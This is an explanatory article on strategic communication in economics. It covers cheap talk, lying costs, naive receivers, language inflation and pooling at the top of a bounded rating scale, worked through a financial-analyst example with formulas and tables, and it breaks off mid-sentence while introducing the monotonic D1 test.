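# Lying costs, naive receivers and language inflation in strategic reporting

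## Literal meaning, lying and the cheap talk benchmark

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that deals with people who know something, report it to others, and would gain if those others believed something slightly different. In a standard example, a financial analyst has studied a company and knows how good an investment its shares are. Her clients do not, and they decide how much to buy after reading her rating. Her bank earns fees from the company for selling its shares to the public, so she gains when clients buy, and the clients know this. Game theorists study what she will write and how much her clients can learn from it.

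Economists call the analyst the *sender* and the client the *receiver*. The *state*, written t, is the fact that only the sender knows, here the quality of the share on a scale from 0 to 1. A sender of "type 0.6" knows that t = 0.6. Her rating is the *message*. The client's purchase is the *action*, written a, in units such that a client who knew the state would choose a = t. The analyst would like him to choose a = t + b, where b is her *bias*. If b = 0.1 and t = 0.6, the best purchase is 0.6 for the client and 0.7 for the analyst. She does not want him to buy without limit, because a client who loses heavily may take his business elsewhere.

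The predicted behavior is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a rule for writing messages and a rule for reacting to them that neither side has a reason to change. In every state, the sender picks the message that is best for her given how the receiver will react, and he picks the action that is best for him given what he believes after reading it. His beliefs must also be consistent with her rule. If only types 0.6 and 0.8 write "buy", and the two are equally common, a client who reads "buy" must assign each a probability of one half.

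A type *separates* if it sends a message that no other type sends, so the receiver learns the state exactly. Types *pool* if they send the same message, so the receiver learns only that the state is one of theirs. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) uses "separating equilibrium" and "pooling equilibrium" only for the extreme cases in which every type separates or all types send the same message, but some types can separate while others pool in the same equilibrium.

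### What cheap talk can convey

Talk is *cheap* when messages are costless to send and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) worked out how much information the sender conveys under these conditions, and its model became the benchmark for the field. In the most common version, every state t between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When the receiver takes action a, the receiver loses (a − t)² and the sender loses (a − t − b)², where b is the sender's bias. The message appears in neither formula, so it matters only through what the receiver infers from it.

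Precise, honest reporting cannot last in this setting. Suppose clients take every rating at face value and b = 0.1. An analyst of type 0.6 who reports 0.6 gets a purchase of 0.6 and a loss of 0.01, so she reports 0.7 instead, which gets her the purchase she wants and no loss. Clients who anticipate this subtract 0.1 from every rating. She then does better to report 0.8, which they read as 0.7, and clients who foresee that subtract 0.2. Neither formula limits this escalation, because her loss depends on the purchase and not directly on the rating she reports.

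Coarser communication is still possible in equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one contains the state, so all types within an interval pool. A vague message can be credible where a precise one is not, because the sender can exaggerate only by moving to a different interval. An analyst who wants the client to buy slightly more than is best for the client may find that the next message up leads to purchases too large even for her.

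A smaller bias allows finer intervals. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) uses a formula from the original model that gives at most seven intervals at b = 0.01, three at b = 0.05 and two at b = 0.1. Once b reaches 1/4, there is only one interval, so the client learns nothing from any rating and buys 0.5, the best purchase for someone who knows only that all states are equally likely.

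Even with a small bias, communication may fail. If clients ignore ratings, the analyst has no reason to make them informative, and if the ratings are uninformative, clients are right to ignore them. Sobel calls this a babbling equilibrium and notes that every cheap talk game has one, even when both sides want the same thing. The benchmark therefore predicts a range of outcomes, from babbling to the finest division that the bias allows. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides expect to do best with the finest division before the state is known, which is the usual reason for focusing on it. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs flaws in their existence proof, though the theorem was correct.

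The analyst gains nothing from her incentive to mislead. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, call the bias self-defeating in equilibrium. A rational client allows for it, so his purchases are right on average given his information. But the bias destroys information, which hurts her as well as the client. At b = 1/4 her average loss is 1/12 + b², or about 0.146. If the client knew the state, it would be only b², or 0.0625, so she would be better off if she could commit to telling the truth.

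### Why cheap talk cannot explain exaggeration

In practice, people in the sender's position seem to overstate. Analysts whose banks have business with a company tend to rate its shares too favourably. Kartik and colleagues also cite advertisers who overpraise their products and academic advisers who write overly positive letters for their students. The cheap talk benchmark does not address this pattern, though a theory of communication between people with different interests should.

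For example, in a two-interval equilibrium with a bias of 0.1, the analyst writes "buy" about shares in the upper interval and "hold" about shares in the lower one. If she swaps the words and clients know it, they buy more when they read "hold". Every purchase and payoff is the same as before, so neither side has a reason to change, and the swapped version is also an equilibrium. "Superb" and "outstanding" would work equally well, and so would "dreadful" and "poor". Kartik and colleagues call cheap talk messages "fully interchangeable". The theory determines how many different messages can carry information, but it is consistent with any vocabulary. Calling one of these vocabularies inflated means nothing within the model, because the model contains no standard from which a word could depart.

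The missing standard is *literal meaning*, which is what a message means by ordinary convention, whatever the receiver infers from it. Kartik assigns every message to exactly one state, so the size of a false claim can be expressed as a number. For example, "The quality is 0.8" and "you should believe that the quality is 0.8" both belong to the state 0.8, and a sender of type 0.6 who uses either one overstates by 0.2.

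A dictionary doesn't change any prediction if nobody's payoff depends on it, though, because the analyst and her clients can still swap words as freely as before. Literal meaning matters when it affects someone's payoff, for instance because the sender's payoff falls as her claim moves further from the truth, or because some clients take her words literally. We can then define *language inflation* as claims that are systematically higher than those the sender would make if the receiver already knew the state. She can't change the beliefs of a receiver who knows the state, so whatever she adds when he doesn't know it comes from trying to influence him.

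### Lying and deceiving

Once messages have literal meanings, we can distinguish lying from deception. A *lie* is a message whose literal meaning differs from what the sender knows. *Deception* is inducing a belief in the receiver that the sender knows to be wrong, and both true and false messages can do this.

Suppose the analyst writes that a company's profits rose by a fifth last year. This is true, but she knows the whole rise came from selling an office building, and she expects readers to conclude that the business is growing. She has deceived them without lying. Now suppose instead that she rates every share 0.1 above its true quality, and all her clients know this and subtract 0.1. Her rating of 0.7 for a share of quality 0.6 is a lie, but it deceives no one because nobody ends up with a false belief.

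Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, formally distinguishes lying from deception, so that a lie need not deceive and deception need not involve a lie. Whether lying is always a form of deceiving is one of the central definitional questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Economists also differ on what counts as deception. Kartik and colleagues use the term only when the sender creates a false belief and exploits it to her own advantage.

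They also distinguish deception from withholding information, which leaves the other side with an imprecise belief but not an incorrect one. By that standard, an analyst who reports only an interval, as in the benchmark, deceives nobody. A client who learns that a share is in the upper interval knows less than the analyst but believes nothing false.

### Two changes to the benchmark

The first way to give words weight is to charge the sender for false ones. Let m be the state that she claims. Her loss becomes

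(a − t − b)² + k(m − t)²,

where the second term is the *lying cost* and k is its intensity. The truth costs her nothing, and a lie twice as large costs four times as much. With k = 1, type 0.6 pays 0.01 to claim 0.7 and 0.04 to claim 0.8, so each round of the race between overstatement and discounting now has a price, and the price rises. At k = 0 the formula is the benchmark again. This squared form is the worked example in Kartik; his general model needs only that, for a given truth, each further step away from the cheapest claim costs more than the last.

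The other change leaves the sender's costs alone and alters the audience. A *naive* receiver believes the literal message, so he reads a claim of m and buys m. A *strategic* receiver knows how senders report in equilibrium and discounts accordingly. If the chance of meeting a naive client is q, the analyst's expected loss is

(1 − q)(a − t − b)² + q(m − t − b)²,

where a is what a strategic client buys. No fine and no effort appears here, and still the wording matters to her. If she claims 0.9 for a share of quality 0.6, her naive clients buy 0.9, which is more than the 0.7 that she wants them to buy. Credulity tempts her to exaggerate and also gives her a reason of her own to stop. Kartik and colleagues analyse both changes within one framework, because in both the claim enters the sender's payoff directly instead of working only through what a rational receiver infers. Their framework also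 has room for receivers who are neither fully naive nor fully strategic and who follow some fixed rule of thumb, such as a cautious reading of whatever they hear.

One of the three sources of lying costs that Kartik names is checking after the fact, as when a tax authority audits some returns at random and punishes the false ones. If the chance of detection is fixed and the fine grows faster than the lie, the expected penalty has the shape the model assumes. For example, an audit rate of one in twenty and a fine of 20(m − t)² give k = 1.

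Lying costs can also come from the work of falsification. A manager who wants to report higher profits has to spend time and money making the books show them, even if no auditor ever looks. The message is then more like evidence than a remark, and the true state is what that evidence would show if he left it alone.

The last source is a dislike of lying itself, and Kartik cites as evidence laboratory experiments in which false messages carried no direct penalty. He assumes that people dislike making statements that are literally untrue, and leaves for later research the possibility that the dislike depends on what the listener ends up believing. This choice matters for the analyst who adds 0.1 to every rating, because she bears a lying cost if she dislikes saying something false but not if she only dislikes misleading people.

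Pay and reputation can also make lying costly for an analyst. Kartik treats pay that depends more heavily on accurate assessments as a higher k. But the cost of lying need not take the same form for every source. Kartik assumes that larger lies cost disproportionately more, and acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption. It is easy to defend for fines designed to rise that way. It is harder to defend for conscience, since the squared formula does not describe a person who feels equally bad about every lie, large or small.

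## How a lying cost leads to exaggeration and still reveals the truth

A lying cost makes the sender exaggerate, but a receiver who understands the sender's incentives can still work out the exact state. Kartik and colleagues proved this for states with no upper limit. Suppose the analyst now forecasts a share's price instead of rating its quality. The price t and her claim m can each be any number from 0 upward. If the client buys a, the analyst's loss is (a − t − b)² + k(m − t)², as before. The client is strategic throughout, and the numerical examples use b = 0.5 and k = 1.

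### Why honest forecasts do not last

Suppose the client believes every forecast. An honest analyst gets a purchase of t, which is 0.5 less than she wants, so her loss is 0.5² = 0.25. If she adds 0.01 to the forecast, the shortfall drops to 0.49 and the loss from it to 0.2401, while the lying cost is only 0.0001. A small exaggeration adds very little lying cost because a squared cost is flat at its minimum, while the loss from the shortfall falls roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. Her best choice is to add b/(1 + k), which is 0.25 here. A higher k reduces this exaggeration, but it remains positive for every k.

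A client who foresees this subtracts 0.25 from each forecast. She then does best to add 0.375, and once he subtracts that, she adds 0.4375. In the cheap talk benchmark, these adjustments never ended. Here each increase is half the previous one, and the exaggeration settles at 0.5, or b/k in general. At that point, exaggerating slightly more would add as much to her lying cost as it gained her.

But the same markup can't work for every type. Type 0 would have to claim 0.5 just to show that she is the lowest type. If she claimed 0 instead, the client could not infer a price below 0, so he would presumably still buy 0, and she would avoid the lying cost of 0.25. Low types must therefore exaggerate less than high types.

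### Deriving the claim function

The claim function ρ(t) gives the state that type t claims in equilibrium. When every type separates, choosing a claim amounts to choosing which type to impersonate. If type t makes the claim that belongs to type s, the client buys s, and her loss is

(s − t − b)² + k(ρ(s) − t)².

In equilibrium, she must do best by making her own claim, so this loss must be smallest at s = t. Its rate of change as s rises is

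2(s − t − b) + 2k(ρ(s) − t)ρ′(s),

where ρ′(s) is the slope of the claim function. Setting s = t, requiring the result to be zero and dividing by 2 gives

ρ′(t) · k(ρ(t) − t) = b.

The right-hand side is the benefit of passing for a slightly higher type. The left-hand side is the cost of doing so, which depends on how much the claim has to rise and on the marginal cost of exaggeration. If type t told the truth, ρ(t) − t would be zero, so the marginal cost would also be zero and could not offset the benefit. No type above the lowest can therefore be honest in a separating equilibrium of this kind.

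Many functions satisfy the equation, and they differ in what the lowest type claims. The usual choice is the *Riley condition*, under which the lowest type makes the same claim as it would if the receiver knew the state, so here ρ(0) = 0. Once the client recognises her, he will buy 0 from her anyway, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. Weng, Wu and Yin (2023), in *Linear Riley equilibria in quadratic signaling games*, define a Riley equilibrium as the separating equilibrium that gives every type of sender the highest payoff she can get in any separating equilibrium. Economists therefore also call this least-cost separation.

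To solve the equation, let v be the exaggeration, ρ(t) − t. Its slope v′ is ρ′ − 1, so the equation becomes

v′ = (b/k − v)/v.

The exaggeration rises as long as it is below b/k, and more and more slowly as it gets close. Integrating from v = 0 at t = 0 gives

t = −v − (b/k) ln(1 − kv/b).

This solution is implicit, since it gives the state for each amount of exaggeration v, but it still shows what high types do. As t grows without limit, the logarithm must grow too, which requires v to approach b/k. The claim ρ(t) therefore approaches t + b/k, the same markup at which exaggeration and discounting settled.

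Kartik writes the same solution in terms of the claim, as e^(−kρ/b) = 1 − (k/b)(ρ − t). This version is more useful to the client, who sees the claim and wants the state. Solving it for t gives his rule for reading a forecast of m:

t = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

He discounts a forecast of 0 by nothing and a very high forecast by almost exactly b/k.

### Why no type gains from a large lie

The derivation compared each claim only with its close neighbours, so type 0.1 might still gain by jumping to the claim of type 3. *Single crossing* rules this out. In this model, it means that raising a high claim further costs higher types less. Raising a forecast from 1.0 to 1.2 costs type 0.4 an extra 0.28 but costs type 0.7 only 0.16, because the higher claim is closer to the truth for type 0.7.

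Mailath and von Thadden (2010), in *Incentive Compatibility and Differentiability*, explain the condition with the standard example of schooling. Able workers can show their ability through education if further education costs them less than it costs less able workers. If the reverse were true, no separating equilibrium would exist, because less able workers would always find it worthwhile to copy the able ones.

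In the quadratic case, we can check every deviation at once. The equation holds for type s too, so 2k(ρ(s) − s)ρ′(s) = 2b. Substituting this into the rate of change of type t's loss leaves

2(s − t)(1 + kρ′(s)).

This is positive when s is above t and negative when s is below t, so her loss keeps growing as she moves further from her own claim in either direction.

The remaining gap in the derivation is its assumption that ρ has a slope. An equilibrium rule might contain jumps, and we can't check for them in advance because the rule is what we are solving for. Mailath (1987), in *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types*, showed that for types on an interval, the incentive constraints themselves imply a smooth rule, provided that either a starting condition or a condition resembling single crossing holds. Kartik and colleagues extended his analysis to a scale with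 no top. They handled the bottom of the scale, where ρ starts out infinitely steep, by solving for the state as a function of the claim.

Their uniqueness result covers only smooth claim functions. Mailath and von Thadden later proved that claim functions are also smooth on scales without a limit, under conditions that the quadratic example meets. Any separating equilibrium in which the lowest type is honest must therefore follow the curve derived above. Mailath and von Thadden also report that one of Mailath's original theorems, on when a smooth rule satisfies the incentive constraints, is incorrect as stated. The lying-cost result doesn't depend on that theorem, because Kartik and colleagues check those constraints directly.

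### How the client reads a forecast

With b = 0.5 and k = 1, the client's rule is t = m − 0.5(1 − e^(−2m)). The table applies it to four forecasts.

| Forecast | Client's discount | State he infers and buys | Analyst's lying cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |

In each row the forecast is a lie, but the client discounts it by the amount of the exaggeration and ends up with the right price. The analyst gets the same purchase as if he could see the state himself, and she also bears the lying cost.

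She would like to stop exaggerating, but her loss rises if she does so alone. Suppose type 0.70 forecasts 0.70. The client can't tell that this forecast is honest. Analysts who follow the equilibrium rule forecast 0.70 when the price is about 0.32, so he buys 0.32. Her lying cost disappears, but the purchase is so far below the 1.20 she wants that her total loss rises from 0.45 to 0.77. Smaller changes to her forecast also raise her loss. If she forecasts 1.00, he buys 0.57, and if she forecasts 1.30, he buys 0.84. Her loss is about 0.49 in both cases.

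Kartik compares this waste to Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers pay for schooling that doesn't make them more productive because employers assume that workers without it are less able. Analysts as a group would be better off if they all told the truth and clients believed them, because clients would make the same purchases and no analyst would bear a lying cost. But each analyst would then gain by adding 0.25 to her forecasts, so the exaggeration would start again.

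### The price of revealing the truth

For types far up the scale, the exaggeration is close to b/k, so the lying cost is close to k(b/k)², or b²/k. That is 0.25 in the example. With k = 0.1, high types exaggerate by 5 and incur a lying cost of 2.5, and with k = 0.01, they exaggerate by 50 and incur a lying cost of 25. A lower k makes the sender worse off. The benefit of passing for a slightly higher type does not depend on k, and only the cost of exaggerating further can offset it. When k is small, she has to exaggerate a great deal before that cost is high enough to stop her.

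The implicit solution implies that type t's lying cost never exceeds 2bt, even though b²/k grows without limit as k falls. At k = 0.01, type 1 forecasts a little over 10 and bears a lying cost of about 0.9, while the highest types bear 25. As k falls, a type has to be further up the scale before its lying cost comes close to b²/k.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the fines for lying halves the amount that high types pay. Suppose the lying cost comes from random audits and k = 1. Doubling the fine for a lie of any given size raises k to 2, so high types cut their exaggeration from 0.5 to 0.25, and the average fine they pay falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Fines transfer money to the authority, but when the lying cost is the time a manager spends falsifying accounts, nobody benefits from it.

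The analyst may even wish that the client didn't read her forecasts. Suppose prices cluster around 20 with a variance of 1, and k = 0.1. Her lying cost is close to 2.5. If the client ignored her and always bought 20, she could report honestly with no lying cost, and the imprecise purchases would add only 1 to her average loss. But the client would not go on ignoring her, because she would have no reason to lie, so her forecasts would be accurate and he would want to read them. The simplest form of babbling, in which the client ignores the analyst, therefore disappears as soon as there is any lying cost.

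Kartik and colleagues conclude that full revelation is possible for any k above zero but impossible at k = 0. They note that with a bias that never shrinks to nothing, cheap talk conveys only intervals, even when the scale has no top. *Truth and Deception* (2026) reports a similar discontinuity in a model where the sender also dislikes giving the receiver false beliefs. With no lying cost, no range of states separates fully, but with a small positive cost, a linear equilibrium becomes fully informative.

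The full-revelation result is therefore less reassuring than it sounds when the lying cost k is tiny. It requires an analyst who wants the client to buy only 0.5 too much to publish forecasts that are 50 too high, and the client to subtract the 50. Hardly anyone would recognise such forecasts as ordinary exaggeration. The predicted markup is modest when k is moderate, and experienced clients could plausibly learn to remove it.

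The squared cost is convenient but not essential. Kartik and colleagues require that the cost rise faster as the lie grows, that high claims be less costly for higher types, and that the benefit of seeming slightly higher be bounded.

### Other equilibria

Kartik and colleagues point out that there are other separating equilibria besides the least-cost one, one for each higher starting claim, and in these even the lowest type exaggerates. In one of them, every type in the example adds exactly 0.5. If type t then forecasts t + 0.5 + x, the client buys t + x, and type t's loss is 0.5 + 2x², which is smallest when x is zero. This rule is simpler than the curve, but every type bears a higher lying cost. Economists often assume linear rules like this in applied work. Weng and colleagues show that the assumption is right for some classic signalling models, but that others have nonlinear Riley equilibria.

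Under the uniform markup, type 0 could save money by claiming 0, so the markup is an equilibrium only if the client punishes low forecasts in a strange way. For example, he might treat every forecast below 0.5 as coming from type 2 and buy 2. Low types want so much less than 2 that they would rather exaggerate, and higher types would have to understate heavily to get him to buy 2. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because no type makes such a forecast in equilibrium, so the client never learns that he is wrong.

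Many signalling models exclude such cases automatically. As Mailath and von Thadden explain, if senders always want to seem as high as possible, the worst outcome for any sender is to be taken for the lowest type. The lowest type therefore has nothing to lose by acting as it would under full information, and the Riley condition follows. That argument doesn't apply here because the analyst wants the client to buy only 0.5 more than he should, so a belief that is much too high can hurt her more than one that is too low.

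Equilibria in which types pool can also exist, at least in special cases. Kartik and colleagues mention that with few enough naive receivers, interval reporting like that in the benchmark can survive, though it too depends on implausible reactions to unexpected messages. They do not prove that reasonable beliefs always select separation. They follow the common practice of studying separating equilibria where these exist, and suggest that a refinement called monotone D1 would select them.

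The basic D1 test requires the receiver to attribute an unexpected message to the type with the strongest reason to send it, which would rule out reading a forecast of 0 as a sign of a high price. Ramey's (1996) *D1 signaling equilibria with multiple signals and a continuum of types* proved that D1 equilibria exist and are unique for a class of games with types on a closed interval. This result gives the approach some support but does not cover a scale without a top. Mailath and von Thadden are cautious about refinements in general and say that the intuitive case for some of their implications seems less persuasive than the formal one. The least-cost equilibrium is still the most sensible prediction here because the alternatives require clients to hold beliefs that are hard to defend, but the equilibrium conditions alone do not establish it.

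### What the client has to know

The client can undo the exaggeration only if he knows b and k. Suppose k is 1 but he thinks it is 2, so he subtracts 0.25 from high forecasts instead of 0.5. The analyst knows he does this, and her best response is to exaggerate by 0.375. He then buys 0.125 too much without noticing.

The truth is harder to infer if analysts differ in bias and the receiver can't tell them apart. A forecast of 3.0 could come from an analyst with a bias of 0.5 who knows that the price is 2.5, or from an unbiased one who knows that it is 3.0. Kartik and colleagues contrast their result with a cheap talk model by Morgan and Stocken, in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased. That model has no fully separating equilibrium, even on an unlimited scale. It doesn't include lying costs, so it doesn't show what would happen with them, but its receiver has the same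 difficulty interpreting a forecast that could come from either kind of analyst.

Full revelation also requires that a higher claim always be available, because each type above the lowest claims to be higher than it is. A share price meets this requirement because it has no upper limit, but a rating from 0 to 1 does not. In the example, type 0.57 already claims 1.00, so on a 0-to-1 scale no higher type could make a distinct, higher claim.

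## Why the highest types pool when the scale has a top

Suppose the analyst goes back to rating shares on a scale from 0 to 1, with every quality equally likely. Her loss is still (a − t − b)² + k(m − t)², but now neither the quality t nor her claim m can exceed 1. Kartik proved that she can't reveal every quality on such a scale, however large k is. In the equilibria he studies, low types exaggerate and separate as they did with share prices, while the highest types all claim 1, so the client no longer learns their exact quality.

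The examples use b = 0.25 and k = 1 unless stated otherwise. Cheap talk conveys nothing at this bias, so anything the client learns is due to the lying cost.

### Why claims run out before types do

Every separating type above the lowest claims more than the truth, so claims reach the top of the scale before types do. The client's rule for reading a claim, t = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)), tells us when this happens. Setting m = 1 gives the highest type that could separate:

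t̄ = 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)).

In the example, t̄ is 0.75. Type 0.75 has to claim 1, and type 0.80 would have to claim 1.05, which the scale does not allow. The formula depends only on the ratio of k to b. If the lying cost becomes ten times as large, t̄ rises to 0.975, but no finite lying cost raises it to 1.

The exaggeration cannot shrink to zero at the top of the scale, with type 1 claiming exactly 1 and everyone below her claiming slightly less. The claim function must satisfy ρ′(t) · k(ρ(t) − t) = b. When the exaggeration, ρ(t) − t, is small, a slightly bigger lie adds almost nothing to the lying cost, so types can stay apart only if claims rise steeply from one type to the next. But if claims rise faster than the truth, the exaggeration grows again.

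Starting the curve higher does not help either. If type 0 claims more than 0, the exaggeration never falls below the smaller of her starting claim and b/k, so claims still reach 1 too early.

Kartik states Theorem 1 for *monotone* equilibria, in which a higher type never makes a lower claim. He adds that when the truth has the lowest lying cost for every type, as it does here, full separation is impossible even if claims are not monotone or the analyst randomises.

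### Where separation stops

In Kartik's Theorem 2, there can instead be a cutoff, c. Types below c follow the separating curve ρ(t), starting from an honest type 0, and types above c claim 1. Suppose for now that everyone above the cutoff sends the same message. A client who sees a rating of 1 then knows only that the quality is between c and 1, so he buys the midpoint, (1 + c)/2.

The cutoff in the example must be below 0.75. If separation continued up to 0.75, the types above it would get a purchase of about 0.88. Type 0.74 would claim 0.985 and get 0.74, although she wants 0.99. Raising her claim to 1 would add less than 0.01 to her lying cost and get her 0.88, so she would join the pool. The types just below her would do the same, and the pool would spread down until joining it was no longer worth the bigger lie.

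The type at the pool's lower cutoff is indifferent between joining the pool and revealing herself. If she strictly preferred the pool, types slightly below her would want to join it too. If she strictly preferred to reveal herself, types slightly above her would want to leave the pool.

By revealing herself, the cutoff type gets a purchase that is b too low, and her loss is

b² + k(ρ(c) − c)².

If she claims 1, the purchase is (1 − c)/2 above her true quality, and her loss is

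((1 − c)/2 − b)² + k(1 − c)².

Setting the two losses equal and rearranging gives the cutoff equation:

b² − ((1 − c)/2 − b)² = k[(1 − c)² − (ρ(c) − c)²].

The left-hand side is what she gains from the larger purchase, and the right-hand side is the extra lying cost of claiming 1.

With b = 0.25 and k = 1, a numerical solution gives a cutoff of about 0.66. The type just below it claims 0.90 and gets a purchase of 0.66. Her loss is about 0.122, roughly half from the purchase and half from the lie. If she claimed 1, the client would buy 0.83, which is close to the 0.91 she wants. Her loss from the purchase would be only 0.006, but her lying cost would be 0.115, so her total loss would again be about 0.122.

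No other type wants to switch between the separating curve and the pool. Types above the cutoff want larger purchases and find a claim of 1 less of a lie, so the pool suits them better than it suits the cutoff type. Type 0.60, which is below the cutoff, has a loss of 0.12 on the separating curve and would lose 0.16 in the pool. Type 0.70 has a loss of 0.10 in the pool and would lose about 0.13 if she copied the rating of 0.90.

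Nobody gives a rating between 0.90 and 1. If the client saw one, he would assume that it came from the cutoff type and buy 0.66. A rating of 0.95 would therefore get the same purchase as 0.90 but would be a bigger lie for the cutoff type and everyone below her. Types in the pool would save some lying cost by choosing 0.95 instead of 1, but they would lose more from the smaller purchase.

### What the client learns

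The table shows what several types claim and what they get.

| Quality | Rating | Client buys | Analyst's lying cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The analyst with the best share honestly gives it a rating of 1, but the client buys only 0.83 because most analysts who give that rating have worse shares. She has no higher rating to set herself apart. The type 0.70 analyst benefits from giving the same rating, since the client buys 0.13 more than he would if he knew the share's quality.

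Almost everyone in the pool lies, but the client ends up with an imprecise belief rather than a false one, as with the intervals in the cheap talk benchmark.

The share is in the pool with probability 1 − c, and his average squared error there is (1 − c)²/12. Otherwise he makes no error. His expected loss is therefore (1 − c)³/12, or about 0.003, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, when cheap talk conveys nothing.

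The analyst is better off too. Averaged over all qualities, she loses about 0.04 to the penalties for lying. But purchases now follow quality much more closely, so her total average loss is about 0.11, compared with 0.146 under cheap talk. Before she sees the share, she would rather work under these penalties than under none.

### How the lying cost moves the cutoff

Now suppose the bias is larger, at b = 0.5. The table shows how the equilibrium changes with k.

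| k | Highest type that could separate | Cutoff | Purchase after a rating of 1 | Client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.004 |

A higher k raises the cutoff for two reasons. Low types exaggerate less, so claims reach the top of the scale only at a higher type, and jumping to a rating of 1 carries a higher lying cost. Kartik's Proposition 3 shows that with a single pool, a cutoff above zero always rises with k. The client then learns strictly more, because the types that leave the pool reveal themselves and those that had already separated still do.

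At k = 0.25, everyone claims 1 and the client learns nothing. There is still room on the scale for types up to 0.21 to separate, but they prefer not to. We can see why by looking at type 0, who has the most to lose from claiming 1. If she reports 0, the client buys 0 and her loss is b². If she joins everyone else at 1, the client buys 0.5 and her loss is (1/2 − b)² + k. She prefers to join them when

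b² − (1/2 − b)² ≥ k,

which simplifies to

b ≥ k + 1/4.

If this holds, every other type also prefers the pool. When b = 0.5, it holds for any k up to 0.25.

An analyst with a good share would do worse by reporting honestly. The client takes any rating below 1 as a sign of the worst quality, because the worst type saves the most lying cost by claiming less. If type 0.80 reported 0.80, the client would buy nothing. She would avoid a lying cost of 0.01, but her total loss would rise from 0.65 to 1.69.

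The lying cost doesn't help the client in this case, and it hurts the analyst. At k = 0.25 she bears an average lying cost of about 0.08 and gets the same purchase of 0.5 as under cheap talk. A penalty can therefore hurt liars without making any of them reveal the truth.

The condition also implies that a lying cost raises the bias at which ratings stop conveying information from 1/4, the threshold under cheap talk, to k + 1/4. At k = 1, for instance, ratings remain informative for any bias below 1.25, even though an analyst with a bias above 1 wants the client to buy more than the best share would justify, whatever share she is selling.

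### When several pools share the top claim

A single pool may be too wide if the bias is small. The cutoff type c wants a purchase of c + b. If she reveals herself, the client buys c, which is b too little. If the midpoint of the pool is more than 2b above c, claiming 1 gets her a purchase more than b too high and requires a bigger lie, so she would rather reveal herself. A single pool can therefore be at most 4b wide.

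Separation can't continue past t̄, so the types above t̄ have to pool. They can form a single pool only if 1 − t̄ is at most 4b. Kartik shows that this condition is also sufficient, and that it holds whenever k or b is at least 1/4.

When b = 0.05 and k = 0.1, the types from t̄ = 0.57 to 1 can't all fit into a single pool, because such a pool could be at most 0.2 wide.

Kartik solves this by letting the analyst make the same claim in different words, all of which cost a given type the same. For example, she might attach a short comment to her rating, with only the rating able to be a costly lie. Kartik gives the example of a firm that can manipulate its earnings report only at a cost but can explain the results however it likes for free.

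Among analysts who claim 1, the comment is then cheap talk, and it can divide them into intervals as in the benchmark. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.1, types below about 0.55 separate. Types between 0.55 and 0.67 give a rating of 1 with one comment, perhaps "a sound investment", and the client buys 0.61. Types above 0.67 give the same rating with another comment, perhaps "our best idea this year", and he buys 0.84. The analyst at the 0.67 boundary wants him to buy 0.72, about midway between the two purchases, so she is indifferent between the comments.

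In the cheap talk benchmark, each pool must also be 4b (0.2 here) wider than the one below it. If b is 1/4 or more, a second pool would have to be wider than the whole scale, so there can be only one pool.

With costly ratings and free comments together, the client's expected loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.016 in the most informative cheap talk equilibrium at the same bias. But he has to read the comments as well as the ratings. If he saw only the ratings, no equilibrium of this kind would exist at these values of b and k.

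### Why pooling happens only at the top

As with share prices, other equilibria could exist if receivers reacted strangely to claims that nobody makes. For example, types might pool in the middle of the scale.

Suppose types from 0.4 to 0.6 all claim 0.7, so the client buys 0.5. With b = 0.25, type 0.6 wants the client to buy 0.85, which is much more than 0.5. If nobody claims 0.71 and the client would take that claim as a sign of quality 0.6 or better, type 0.6 will claim 0.71. The pool can survive only if a slightly higher claim doesn't raise the client's estimate of the share's quality. A pool at the top of the scale doesn't have this problem because there is no higher claim to make.

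This reasoning goes back to *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990), which studies games with finitely many types and a highest possible signal. It assumes that every sender wants the receiver to take as high an action as possible, that better types make the receiver willing to take higher actions, and that better types are more willing to send high signals. Under these conditions, the D1 test implies that if some type uses a signal in equilibrium, the receiver can't attribute a higher, unexpected signal to any worse type. The best type in a pool can therefore reveal herself by sending a slightly higher signal, unless the pool is at the maximum.

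Cho and Sobel also showed how to construct the equilibrium from the bottom up. The lowest type compares her best payoff from revealing herself with her payoff from joining everyone else at the highest signal. If she prefers the pool, all types pool. Otherwise she reveals herself, and the next type makes the same comparison, but can reveal herself only with a signal that no lower type wants to copy. This continues until some type prefers the pool, and all higher types then join it. With finitely many types, the borderline type may have to randomise between revealing herself and pooling.

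Their result doesn't carry over directly, because Kartik's analyst doesn't always want the client to think as highly of a share as possible. With b = 0.05, type 0.2 wants a purchase of 0.25 and would dislike a purchase of 1. This is also why several pools can share the top claim in his model but not in theirs. If every sender wanted the highest possible action, everyone making the top claim would choose whichever comment led to the largest purchase.

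Kartik therefore uses a stronger test, *monotonic D1*, which he takes from Bernheim and Severinov (2003), in *Bequests as Signals*. They developed a theory of why most American parents leave their children exactly equal shares, based on the idea that the division of an estate signals how the parents feel about each child. In Kartik's version, the test has three requirements:

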